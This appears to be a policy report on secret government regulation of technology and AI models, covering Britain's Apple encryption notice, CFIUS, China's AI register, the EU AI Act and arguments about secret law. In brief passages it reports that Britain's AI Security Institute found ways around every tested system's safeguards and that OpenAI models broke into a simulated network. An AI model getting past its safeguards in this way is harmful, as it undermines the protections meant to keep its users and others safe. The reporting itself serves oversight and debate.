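Judges Singh and Johnson refused to keep the hearing's existence secret. They called a hearing that nobody knew about "a truly extraordinary step", though they did not rule one out in an exceptionally rare case. They listed the hearing without naming the parties and held it in private on March 14, so that the government could argue for secrecy without revealing the information it wanted to protect. On April 7 they ruled that the "bare details" of the case could be published.

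The legal test favoured the government, because the tribunal had to accept the home secretary's assessment of the danger unless that assessment was irrational or legally flawed. The tribunal still rejected her conclusion. Its full reasons are in a private judgment, so the public learned that the argument for secrecy had failed but not exactly why. The judges also took care not to confirm that Apple had received a notice.

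The Home Office kept refusing to confirm or deny that the notice existed. This policy is sensible because if officials deny a notice whenever there isn't one, people will take "no comment" to mean that there is one. Officials therefore have to give the same answer every time, even when the truth would be harmless. In February 2026, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the policy against someone who had asked about the notice under Britain's freedom of information law. The Information Commissioner relied on an exemption for information connected with the security agencies, under which officials do not have to show that disclosure would do harm.

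To get around the problem, the tribunal had planned to hear the case on "assumed facts", meaning the judges would decide what the law allowed if such a notice existed. According to Computer Weekly, this would let them hold the hearing in public without confirming anything. The approach suits arguments about what a statute means, but is much less useful for deciding whether a particular notice was proportionate, because that depends on what the notice requires.

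### American pressure and a second notice

US politicians had fewer reasons to stay quiet. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote in February 2025 that forcing a company to open Americans' encrypted data would be an "egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump compared the British demand to something you hear about with China. In August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a way into Americans' data.

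On October 1 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, which Privacy International describes as aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The pressure seems to have narrowed the order, but it came through an allied government whose own citizens' data was at stake, and a small company serving only British customers would not have had that support.

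The secrecy ended in part on November 19, 2026, when Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges who heard the case, ruled that the home secretary had not shown that confirming the notice would damage national security, and confirmed it themselves. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also found the government had broken its own policy. Newspapers had cited official sources, and the judges concluded that ministers, senior officials or political advisers had authorised the briefings. The Home Office replied that leak investigations had found no source, but gave the tribunal no details of them.

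The government had also relaxed the gag selectively, and a minister who can grant exceptions can decide which critics hear the company's side. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter from two members of Congress saying that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff but had barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress.

After the ruling, a government spokesperson acknowledged the notice and defended it. The spokesperson argued that judges can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the online world should be no different. According to Martin, the spokesperson also said the notice only required Apple to remain able to help as it had for years. This is a serious argument, and voters can weigh it better now that ministers are willing to make it in public.

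The notice's contents remain secret, and no court has decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The judges expect much of it to be public, including the question of whether the government can use the power to regulate the security a company offers its customers. As of November 21, new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

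### Foreign investment reviews

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, that examines whether a foreign investment in an American business threatens national security. It reviews deals that give a foreign buyer control, and some smaller stakes in businesses with critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Filing is usually voluntary, but the committee can reopen a deal that nobody reported, so companies often file to be safe.

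The law requires the government to keep the filings confidential and exempts them from FOIA, but the companies can generally announce a review themselves. TikTok, which spent years negotiating with the committee, included a draft agreement in its 2024 court filings.

If the committee sees a risk it can manage, it negotiates a mitigation agreement. The buyer might promise to store data in the United States, keep foreign staff out of certain systems or pay for an outside monitor. These terms can amount to detailed regulation of one company, and the public normally doesn't see them. The committee sometimes discloses penalties for breaking them. In 2024 it announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million over unauthorised access to sensitive data.

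If the parties neither accept the committee's terms nor abandon the deal, the President can block it, and such orders are public. Congress gets an annual report, and a public version gives totals by country and industry. The report for 2023 lists 233 full notices and 109 short declarations. The committee adopted mitigation measures in 35 of the notices, or about 15%. These figures show how often the committee imposes conditions, but not whether those conditions were reasonable or whether it treated similar companies alike.

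### The wind farms in Oregon

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects near a US Navy training site in Oregon. It notified CFIUS only after completing the purchase. The committee ordered Ralls to stop building, and that September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects. Neither told Ralls what evidence they had relied on.

Ralls sued, and in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in its favour. By law, courts can't review the President's decision to block a deal, but the judges held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* that they could still review whether the procedure was fair. Ralls owned property under state law, so the Constitution required the government to tell it of the planned action, show it the unclassified evidence, though not the classified evidence, and let it respond before it lost that property.

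The decision didn't give Ralls its wind farms back, and the two sides settled in 2015. How much the decision helps other companies depends on how much of the evidence in their cases is unclassified. If officials rely on a public map showing that a turbine stands beside restricted airspace, the company can dispute the map or offer to move the turbine. If all the important evidence came from an informant, the company may receive almost none of it.

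An American AI developer could cite *Ralls* if the government shut down its model without explanation. The developer would have to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. That would be easier if the order stopped it from using its own model in the United States than if the order only restricted exports, because courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries.

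### Who is left to object

The statutes behind the FBI's letters, Britain's notices and CFIUS reviews are public, so a lawyer can read them and advise a company that has never received an order. The secrecy mostly covers how the government has used its power against a particular target. By contrast, the US framework for AI models is unpublished. Anyone could find out that officials had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't read the rules for the review.

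A secret order about one target usually leaves the company as the only party that can object. The FBI's suspects don't know about the letters, and iCloud users could not have challenged a notice they didn't know about. Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals brought their own case in Britain, but only after the leak. The tribunal still excluded them from the private part of the September 2026 hearing, where a lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued in their interests. It excluded Apple as well from a closed part, where the same lawyer argued in Apple's interests.

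A company may have little reason to fight an order on behalf of customers who can't know that it did. Most of the harm from a national security letter falls on the customer, while the company pays the lawyers, and only a handful of recipients are known to have gone to court. The 2015 Act makes objecting easier by requiring the government to start the case. Apple had a stronger motive to fight because it sells its products partly on privacy.

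An export control letter may come without a ban on disclosure, and Nvidia, Synopsys and Anthropic all spoke publicly about theirs within days. But in some respects an American exporter has less protection than a company under a British notice. The government doesn't have to consult the exporter or get a judge's approval first, and the licence requirement needn't expire after two years. The exporter also has to stop exporting while it waits for a licence, whereas a British company can put off building a new capability during a review.

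Freedom to speak makes up for some of this, because customers, members of Congress and the press can take up the company's case. But this only helps if the company is willing to speak. A developer negotiating for permission to release its next model may decide that a public quarrel would only delay the release, and if it stays silent for that reason, a judge has no gag order to review.

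## How much do China, the European Union and Britain disclose about their controls on AI models?

China and the European Union publish the rules that AI developers have to follow, including some pass marks and thresholds. The US government has not published such rules for its own pre-release reviews. China's regulators announce which services have passed, but not which ones are held up or why. The EU keeps most of what developers report about safety confidential, but developers can challenge its decisions in court. Britain tests models only with the developer's consent, so it has no binding rule to publish, and its testers choose which results to release.

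### China's register of AI services

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires some companies to assess the security of their service and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, this duty covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, that means almost any chatbot open to the public.

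Article 17 refers back to a 2022 regulation that gave companies ten working days after launch to file. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that chatbots also go through a second procedure, much stricter than the published one. Before launch, the company gives officials test accounts, the officials question the model, and the company adjusts it until they are satisfied. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) also describes the system as pre-market approval.

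In China, companies send the regulator a security self-assessment, a service agreement, their rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. An official standard, in force since November 2025, explains what these should contain. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard, lists 31 types of risk, ranging from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to the disclosure of trade secrets. A company needs at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions, and must update the keywords weekly. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

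The company also needs 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse. The second set has to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that declines every political question can't pass.

The standard does not include the keywords or the questions. It requires at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of eight political and security risks and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, and each company has to decide for itself how to find the other 7,500. Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, so they probably know better than a newcomer what officials want.

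Officials also run their own tests, and Bit Wise found no official information on what these contain. Euronews (2024) cites a *Financial Times* interview with a company whose model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after "guessing and adjusting". This is one company's experience, from before the current standard. Like the NSA, the CAC has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could tell a company which type of risk its model had failed on without revealing the questions.

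### Only the successes

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed China's national filing process, 446 of them that year, according to official figures in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local regulators had registered another 435 applications that run on already filed models. Pi and colleagues found that the public sees only basic facts, such as who developed an algorithm and what it is for, while regulators hold a much longer file.

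The Chinese government doesn't publish failed registrations. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a model that officials are holding up from one that its developer hasn't finished. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had registered. But 60 came from academic institutions that may never have applied, so the share left unregistered is a poor measure of how often officials object.

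### Instructions about chips, travel and foreign users

Chinese officials also reportedly give companies unpublished instructions. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to Huang (2026) in Newtalk's Chinese-language *怕都跑去美國？*.

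China has published regulations, in force since September 15, that allow exit bans on people deemed to endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Huang says these bans apply to citizens who have broken rules such as export controls. The published rules therefore don't seem to account for the reported approvals, which apply to people who have done nothing wrong but know a great deal.

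In July, three unnamed people told Reuters about closed meetings at which Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best AI models, including unreleased ones. The Reuters report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), says the Ministry of Commerce led the meetings and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. Two of the sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. The ministry and the companies did not respond to Reuters.

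Three months later, on October 16, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies and invited public comments until November 15, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposals would restrict some deployments of models abroad. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that they would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

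The Chinese draft is clearer than Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, which left lawyers arguing over whether a company exports a model when it answers a foreign user's prompt. The draft does not count access through websites, apps and programming interfaces as an export, and it also excludes technology that is already public. Companies could read the draft and object to it before the rules were final, but they had to start registering certain transfers on the day it appeared.

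Decisions about particular companies were less open. On October 22 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This was again news of companies that had succeeded. The draft is milder than some of the ideas reported in July, but outsiders can't rule out that officials have privately asked individual developers for more.

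### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If a French company adapts a system solely for the army, the Act requires no disclosure about it. If the company also sells the system to hospitals, the Act covers that use. The Act also leaves national security to the member states. A government that wanted to restrict a model secretly on national security grounds would use its own national law, and the Act would not require it to publish the order.

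The amended Act also excludes systems and models that developers make and use solely for scientific research, according to a law firm's marked-up text (Osborne Clarke, 2026).

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, but it rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The national security exclusion and the confidentiality rule already applied, so they still do. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement.

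### A public threshold and confidential reports

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and it must publish a list of all models with systemic risk. The EU can publish its threshold because it is based on computing power, which a developer can't disguise by training a model to do badly on a test. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a developer with more efficient methods could stay under the threshold and still build something dangerous.

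Developers above the threshold have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most large Western developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that shows how to comply. Signatories give the AI Office a full safety report on each model but publish only a summary, and only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

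Article 78 of the Act requires officials, and the outside experts who help them, to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. Officials may request only the information they strictly need. Members of the public can request the reports under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It does not have to weigh that public interest if it refuses on grounds of public security.

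Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and to request that they restrict or withdraw a model. The Act requires the Commission to publish the list, but it contains no comparable duty to publish these requests. Users in 27 countries would notice if a company withdrew a popular chatbot at the Commission's request, but they might not notice if the Commission requested a change to an unreleased model's safeguards.

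### Britain's testers work by invitation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and it gets access to models by agreement with their developers. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not yet let the institute test their models before release. That July the government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

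In 2025 the British government published broad statements of cooperation with Anthropic and OpenAI. The statements are not legally binding, and they omit the detailed terms of testing, so outsiders can't see whether a developer may delay or veto a publication.

AISI has become more open about which models it tests. In May 2024 it published results for five models under the names of colours, so readers couldn't tell whose they were. In its report of December 1, 2026, it named the two OpenAI models that had broken into its simulated network and disclosed that their cyber safeguards were off. Without that disclosure, readers would have overestimated what an ordinary user could do. It also gave the models' success rate, which helps people who defend networks judge the threat without revealing to attackers which weaknesses the models used.

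The published results don't show what AISI has left out. AISI depends on developers inviting it to test their models, so it has some reason to avoid embarrassing them, and a report that a model is extremely capable may not embarrass its developer much. But AISI has also published unwelcome findings, reporting in late 2025 that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested.

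The British government discloses more about its own software. Pi and colleagues compared China's register with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which requires central government bodies to publish details of the algorithms they use, including impact assessments and steps to reduce risks. No regulator has to approve these algorithms first. Pi and colleagues cite critics who call some registers "transparency theater" because short, general entries can make a system look accountable without helping anyone to challenge it.

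### When Washington decides in private

Lutnick's June letter made no exception for allies. A week after he withdrew the controls, The Straits Times reported that Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" US organisations, which left allies without access.

Suppose a bank in New York and a bank in Frankfurt run the same commercial software, and only the New York bank gets early access to a model that finds flaws. If the New York bank reports a flaw in the shared software, both banks get the fix. But the Frankfurt bank can't use the model to find flaws in code it wrote itself, and attackers may get a similar model before the bank does.

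Secret US controls also deprive allied regulators of information. A developer generally has duties under the AI Act only if it puts a model on the EU market, so if US officials privately persuade a company to keep a model in the United States, the AI Office may never receive a safety report on it. If the company sells the model in Europe, it can't lawfully include a classified American finding in its report.

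AISI faces a different risk, because an American developer may need the US Commerce Department's permission to give it a model. A British law requiring access wouldn't solve this, since the developer would then face contradictory orders from two governments. Britain can learn some things through intelligence channels, as it did with the cryptographic flaws announced in December, but an EU civilian regulator has no comparable relationship with the National Security Agency.

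### Rules, decisions and appeals

| | Are the rules public? | Are decisions about particular models public? | Where can a company appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes for registration; no for reported instructions on chips and travel approval | Successful filings only | Administrative review or the courts |
| European Union | Yes, except for national security measures that member states keep secret | The list of models with systemic risk; other decisions need not be | The Commission, then the EU's courts |
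| Britain | No binding rule on release | AISI publishes selected test results | No AISI decision to appeal |

Chinese law lets companies sue a government agency, including for failing to act on an application. But if officials tell a company to adjust its model and try again, the company has no refusal to challenge in court, and it will need the same officials' approval for its next product.

In the EU, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. It can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A developer facing a secret national security order from a member state would have to rely on that country's courts.

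A British developer can decline AISI's tests. To compel it, ministers would need a power from other law, such as export control law or the power to issue secret notices that they used against Apple. The developer's right of appeal would depend on which power they used.

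## What does secret regulation cost a democracy?

When a government regulates in secret, voters, courts and rival companies can't easily tell a sound decision from a mistaken or dishonest one. The harm is greatest when officials hide that they have acted or hide the rule they are applying, and smaller when they hide only the details of a case. Critics allege four harms from how the United States handled AI models in 2026. Two are documented: users lost a service without an official explanation, and some companies saw a rule that others could not read. The other two, favouritism and uncorrected errors, are still mostly suspicions, partly because secrecy makes them hard to prove or disprove.

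### Policies that work only in secret

Citizens need information to hold a government to account, but some policies they would approve of stop working once everyone knows about them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this dilemma in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) quotes him as saying that citizens can't evaluate such a policy because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy".

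Thompson answers that citizens can at least judge the secrecy. A town can debate whether its police should use unmarked cars without learning which cars are unmarked. Thompson and Amy Gutmann had earlier turned this idea into a test, which Rahul Sagar quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Under this test, officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding the details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review the details afterwards.

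The US framework for reviewing AI models meets only part of this test. The White House has confirmed that the framework exists, so people know officials are withholding it. But the seven withheld pages seem to be the policy itself, including the definition of a covered model. The White House could meet the rest of it by publishing that definition while keeping the NSA's test questions secret.

Sagar objects that giving reasons for a secret can itself do damage, and that the executive decides how much damage is too much. His example is the US intelligence budget. For decades, officials refused to publish even the total. William Colby, a former intelligence chief, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about why it had gone up or down, and that this would soon lead to disclosure of the details. The government has published the total every year since 2007, and the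 details are still secret. Colby was too pessimistic, but Sagar's main point still holds, because outsiders usually can't test such predictions until officials release the information.

### When the secret is a law

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought there could be "no greater legal monstrosity than a secret statute". If people can't read a law, they can't obey it, plan around it or ask their representatives to change it.

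Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley, adds that a law expresses what a political community stands for. *The New Era of Secret Law* (Goitein, 2016) quotes his discussion of the secret Justice Department memos that allowed officials to torture prisoners. Most Americans would never interrogate anyone or be interrogated, but Kutz argues that they still had a stake in those memos. People who can't find out what their state permits can't know whether they agree with it.

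Goitein argues that a duty on officials often gives everyone else a right, contrary to some defenders of secret law, who say that only officials need to know a rule addressed only to them. For example, a limit on wiretapping binds only the people who tap phones but protects anyone who makes a call. The NSA's threshold for covered models is likewise formally addressed to officials, who use it to decide which models to treat as covered, but a developer's launch plans may depend on it.

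Goitein also explains that a secret law is worse than a secret operation because a bad rule applies to many cases and can last for years, while a bad operation may be over in days. Dakota Rudesill, another law professor, similarly distinguishes secret law from secret facts. He has counted 124 provisions in 68 US statutes since 1977 that purport to give classified text the force of law. Goitein found that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel classified at least 20% of the legal opinions it issued from 1998 to 2013. She also found that 807 of the international agreements the United States made from 2004 to 2014, or 42%, were secret. These counts show that secret law is common, but not how much of it affects the public. Some of the provisions Rudesill counted only set budgets or staff numbers.

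Whether the AI framework is secret law depends on the definition. Rudesill's definition, as FAS quotes it, covers withheld "legal authorities that require compliance", so it excludes a truly voluntary framework. Goitein's definition covers any government pronouncement that sets a standard for future conduct and that people treat as binding. By her definition, the framework becomes secret law if developers come to believe they can't safely refuse a review.

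The legal reasoning behind the June letter to Anthropic is a clearer case, because it contradicted BIS's published opinions on remote access to software. A lawyer who relied on those opinions would have given Anthropic the wrong advice. Goitein makes the same complaint about the torture memos, which gave people who read the published law a false idea of the rules officials were following.

### Deep secrets and shallow ones

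Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, measures a secret's depth by how many people know that it exists, how varied those people are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A programme that only one small office knows about is a very deep secret. It becomes shallower if officials tell Congress, and much shallower if the public knows everything except a few details.

Pozen argues that deep secrets are worse, partly because outsiders can't object to or help with something they have never heard of. Suppose officials privately decide that a new model is too dangerous to release because it can attack a certain kind of industrial controller. An engineer at a water company may know that operators replaced nearly all of those controllers last year. She might have called the officials if they had announced that they were worried about industrial equipment, but she has no reason to if she doesn't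 know they are considering the question.

Deep secrets also weaken the argument from consent. Voters can agree in advance that officials may hide certain kinds of detail, and can review the results later. Pozen doubts that they can meaningfully consent to actions they will have no way of learning about. He also suspects that deep secrets lead to more damaging leaks, because an official who objects to one has few people to complain to and may go straight to a newspaper.

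Pozen imagines health officials who discover a new virus in one region and don't yet know how dangerous it is. He concedes that they might reasonably stay silent for a while, because an announcement could cause a panic and stigmatise the people who are ill. But he points out that their expertise in disease doesn't qualify them to decide, on everyone's behalf, whether avoiding a panic matters more than letting people take precautions. Similarly, the NSA's staff can judge what an AI model could do to a network, but they have no special ability to weigh that danger against the model's value to hospitals or small businesses.

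Officials often say that they need privacy to speak frankly, which justifies hiding what they said but not the fact that they met. The justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, and they seem to speak frankly even though the public knows that they meet.

A shallow secret can still do harm, because people may know that a programme exists but be unable to find out that it breaks the law. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct.

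Pozen doubts that secret laws are ever very deep secrets, since the people who enforce them have to know what they say. The AI framework isn't a very deep secret either, because officials in several agencies and staff at many companies have read it. A deep secret in AI regulation is more likely to be a single act, such as a phone call asking a laboratory to shelve a model it hasn't announced. Jim VandeHei has reported that the administration rejected or pulled back several unnamed models, and these may be acts of this kind.

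### Seven years of telephone records

The best-documented test of these arguments is a surveillance programme in which the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the government obtain business records if it could show they were relevant to an investigation of terrorism or foreign spying. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved an order for the bulk collection under this section. The NSA received the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The court accepted that an enormous set of mostly irrelevant records could count as relevant because it probably contained some useful ones.

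The court heard only the government's side, and Goitein notes that no judge wrote an opinion explaining the legal basis until 2013. The secret oversight did catch some abuses. In early 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard. Judge Reggie Walton then restricted the programme for several months. But the violation had gone on for more than two and a half years, and he learned of it because the government reported it.

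Congress renewed section 215 twice while the court's interpretation was secret. The executive branch prepared classified briefing papers for members to read before the votes. But in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not share the paper with the rest of the House, so many representatives who voted were never offered it. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the programme but could not describe it, so he could only warn that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out how their government had interpreted the law.

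They found out in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise the programme.

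In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York came to the same conclusion in *ACLU v. Clapper*, calling the government's interpretation of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The government had argued that Congress approved this interpretation when it renewed the law. The judges replied that Congress could not have approved something that many of its members and the whole public did not know about. The following month Congress let section 215 lapse for two days, then passed a law that ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies.

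Defenders of the programme pointed out that more than a dozen judges of the secret court had approved it over the years and that the intelligence committees knew about it. The two dissenting members of the oversight board thought that counting foiled plots was too narrow a measure, because after an attack abroad the records could quickly show whether the attackers had contacts in the United States. The executive branch also said that terrorists would change their habits if they learned even the general rules.

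In reply to this last argument, Goitein says that Congress publishes the rules for ordinary wiretaps, which could tip off criminals in the same way, and nobody thinks it should stop. She adds that officials supported a successor programme with public rules and said it would give them what they needed. The NSA stopped using that programme in 2019 after technical problems and few useful results, so it doesn't show that a public programme works as well as a secret one. But the secret programme hadn't produced much either, and the NSA didn't blame publicity for the successor's failure.

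Section 215 is only one case, and people study it because it went wrong. A secret interpretation that was legally sound might never have leaked or attracted a lawsuit. Even so, the timing suggests that secrecy helped the government's interpretation of Section 215 survive. It lasted seven years in secret, but less than two years after it became public, an appeals court had rejected it and Congress had replaced the programme. The government could have published its view of the word "relevant" in 2006 without naming anyone it was investigating.

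### Why briefings and leaks both fall short

If the public can't see a secret, someone else has to check it. Sagar finds problems with all the usual candidates. Freedom of information laws depend on officials to say what disclosure would damage, and judges nearly always believe them. Legislators can hear secrets in private, but they see only what the executive shows them. Most members of the Senate intelligence committee didn't know about a different surveillance programme until newspapers revealed it in 2005.

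Sagar thinks briefing more legislators would not solve the problem. A committee controlled by the President's party may protect him, and one controlled by the other party may use what it learns to embarrass him. Voters can't judge which is happening because the evidence is secret. Reviewing decisions years later has a similar weakness, because someone in the executive still has to agree to release the records.

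The remaining safeguard is leaks, which are how Americans learned of most of the controversial programmes after 2001. Leaks don't depend on the good faith of the officials in charge. But nobody elected the leaker or the journalist, and readers usually can't check what an anonymous source says. Sagar cites Judith Miller of the *New York Times*, whose anonymous sources helped persuade Americans that Iraq had banned weapons. Other journalists later exposed the problems with her reporting, so he sees some hope in competition between news organisations. Sagar (2013) later argued that legal, technical and political constraints have made the executive branch unable and unwilling to stop leaks.

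The public knows about the events of 2026 largely because of leaks. Bloomberg published the June letter, and people who attended private briefings described the framework to reporters. Even the public executive order leaked early. Politico published a nearly identical draft on May 22, eleven days before the President signed the order (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

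These leaks also show why Sagar is wary. Unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic gave reporters opposite accounts of how the company had responded to the government. Both groups had an interest in the story, and readers could not tell which was right. But once the letter itself leaked, anyone could read its legal basis.

### Favouritism and retaliation

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing to obtain the framework, alleges that the administration has a history of using regulation to make companies compete for favourable treatment, and that it has retaliated against AI companies that limit how their technology is used. If these allegations are true, the administration could easily use a secret review to reward friends and punish critics.

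It is reasonable to suspect that the June letter was retaliation, because officials had the opportunity and, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a possible motive. But nobody has published evidence that politics caused the letter, and officials soon asked OpenAI to limit a model too.

To prove favouritism, someone has to compare cases. Suppose officials review models from six companies, taking 8, 9 and 10 days for three that have praised the administration and 24, 27 and 30 days for three that have criticised it. If officials published the dates, a reporter would soon notice the pattern, and officials would have to explain it. They might have a good reason, such as greater danger from the critics' models. But if each company knows only how long its own review took, nobody outside the government can see the pattern.

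Secrecy also hurts honest officials. Even if all six reviews had taken about two weeks, the officials could not show they had treated the companies alike, and a company that launched late could still blame politics.

### Companies inside the room

The evidence of unequal access is clearer. Some companies have seen the framework, and three of them commented on a draft, while everyone else has had to rely on news reports. A developer that attended a briefing can ask officials what a vague phrase means and plan its launch around the answer.

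Large companies influence public rules as well, but secret rules also deny small competitors the chance to object. In the US, an agency that wants to make a regulation normally has to publish a draft and invite comments. Goitein explains that Congress required this because it believed that outside experts and the people affected would improve the result. Big companies can still lobby under this procedure, but a start-up can read the proposed definitions and object to them.

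No one has shown that the companies included in the discussions used their position to harm rivals. They may have asked for changes that helped everyone, and they are also the ones that have to wait for reviews. There is also no public evidence that customers have moved to reviewed models. Some companies do have access that others lack, but so far the effect on competition is only predicted.

### Mistakes that outsiders can't correct

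In June, Anthropic could at least dispute the government's view of its model by publishing tests of other models, while the government published no tests of its own. Officials may have had better evidence, so the episode doesn't prove they made a mistake, but it shows that even the company concerned could not check their reasoning.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, describes a related problem in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). The two black boxes are the AI system, because even its developers can't fully explain why it produces a particular answer, and the national security agency using it, because the agency's work is classified. Deeks worries that when an agency uses AI to choose targets or analyse intelligence, legislators and judges won't be able to tell whether the agency is obeying the law, whether the system works,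 or who is responsible when it fails.

Deeks writes mainly about governments using AI, but her argument also applies when they regulate it. Testers can't predict everything a model will do by inspecting its weights, so they infer its abilities from its performance on a limited set of tasks. Scientists normally handle such uncertainty by publishing their methods so that others can look for flaws. If the NSA's benchmark is secret, outside scientists can't tell whether it measures a real danger or just skill at one type of puzzle.

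Officials might mistakenly delay a harmless model, or pass a dangerous one because their test missed what it could do. The public tends to associate censorship with the first mistake, but the second could be worse. Other testers provide a partial check once they have access to a model, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it reported on GPT-6 Astra. They can't check the reasoning behind a decision to stop a model they never receive.

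There is no public evidence that a review under the framework has reached a wrong result, but this is not very reassuring because such an error would probably stay secret. In the telephone records case, the public learned of the government's weak legal argument only because someone leaked a document.

### Users left without an explanation

Users lost a service when Fable 5 went offline in June. Anthropic told them the immediate cause, but the government did not tell them what was wrong with the model, what would bring it back or how long that might take.

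Knowing why officials withdrew a model helps its users decide how to respond. For example, a clinic that uses a model to sort patients' messages would only need a temporary replacement if officials withdrew the model because attackers could use it to break into other people's networks. If they withdrew it because it leaks what users type, the clinic would have to investigate whether it had exposed patients' records. Officials could tell the clinic which problem it faces without explaining how to exploit it.

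Users had to wait for GPT-5.6 but did not lose it, and OpenAI told them roughly why it was delayed. There is little evidence beyond these cases. If officials have quietly stopped other models before launch, people have missed products they never knew about, and nobody can say how many there were or how useful they would have been.

### Does the defence cover an unclassified rule?

The arguments for official secrecy are good when the secret is about an informant or an unfixed flaw, but much weaker when it is a rule that isn't classified. Defenders of secrecy can point out that voters elect the President, that Congress can ask for private briefings, and that publicity sometimes does real harm.

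The government now claims that the framework is classified, so it may not be such a rule. If a court accepts that claim, some of the following objections weaken.

Mokrosinska (2018) observes that most defences of political secrecy treat it as an exception to democratic principles, and looks instead for one based on democratic authority. Pozen offers such a defence, arguing that if voters have approved a system in which certain officials may keep certain secrets, those officials carry out the voters' wishes by keeping them.

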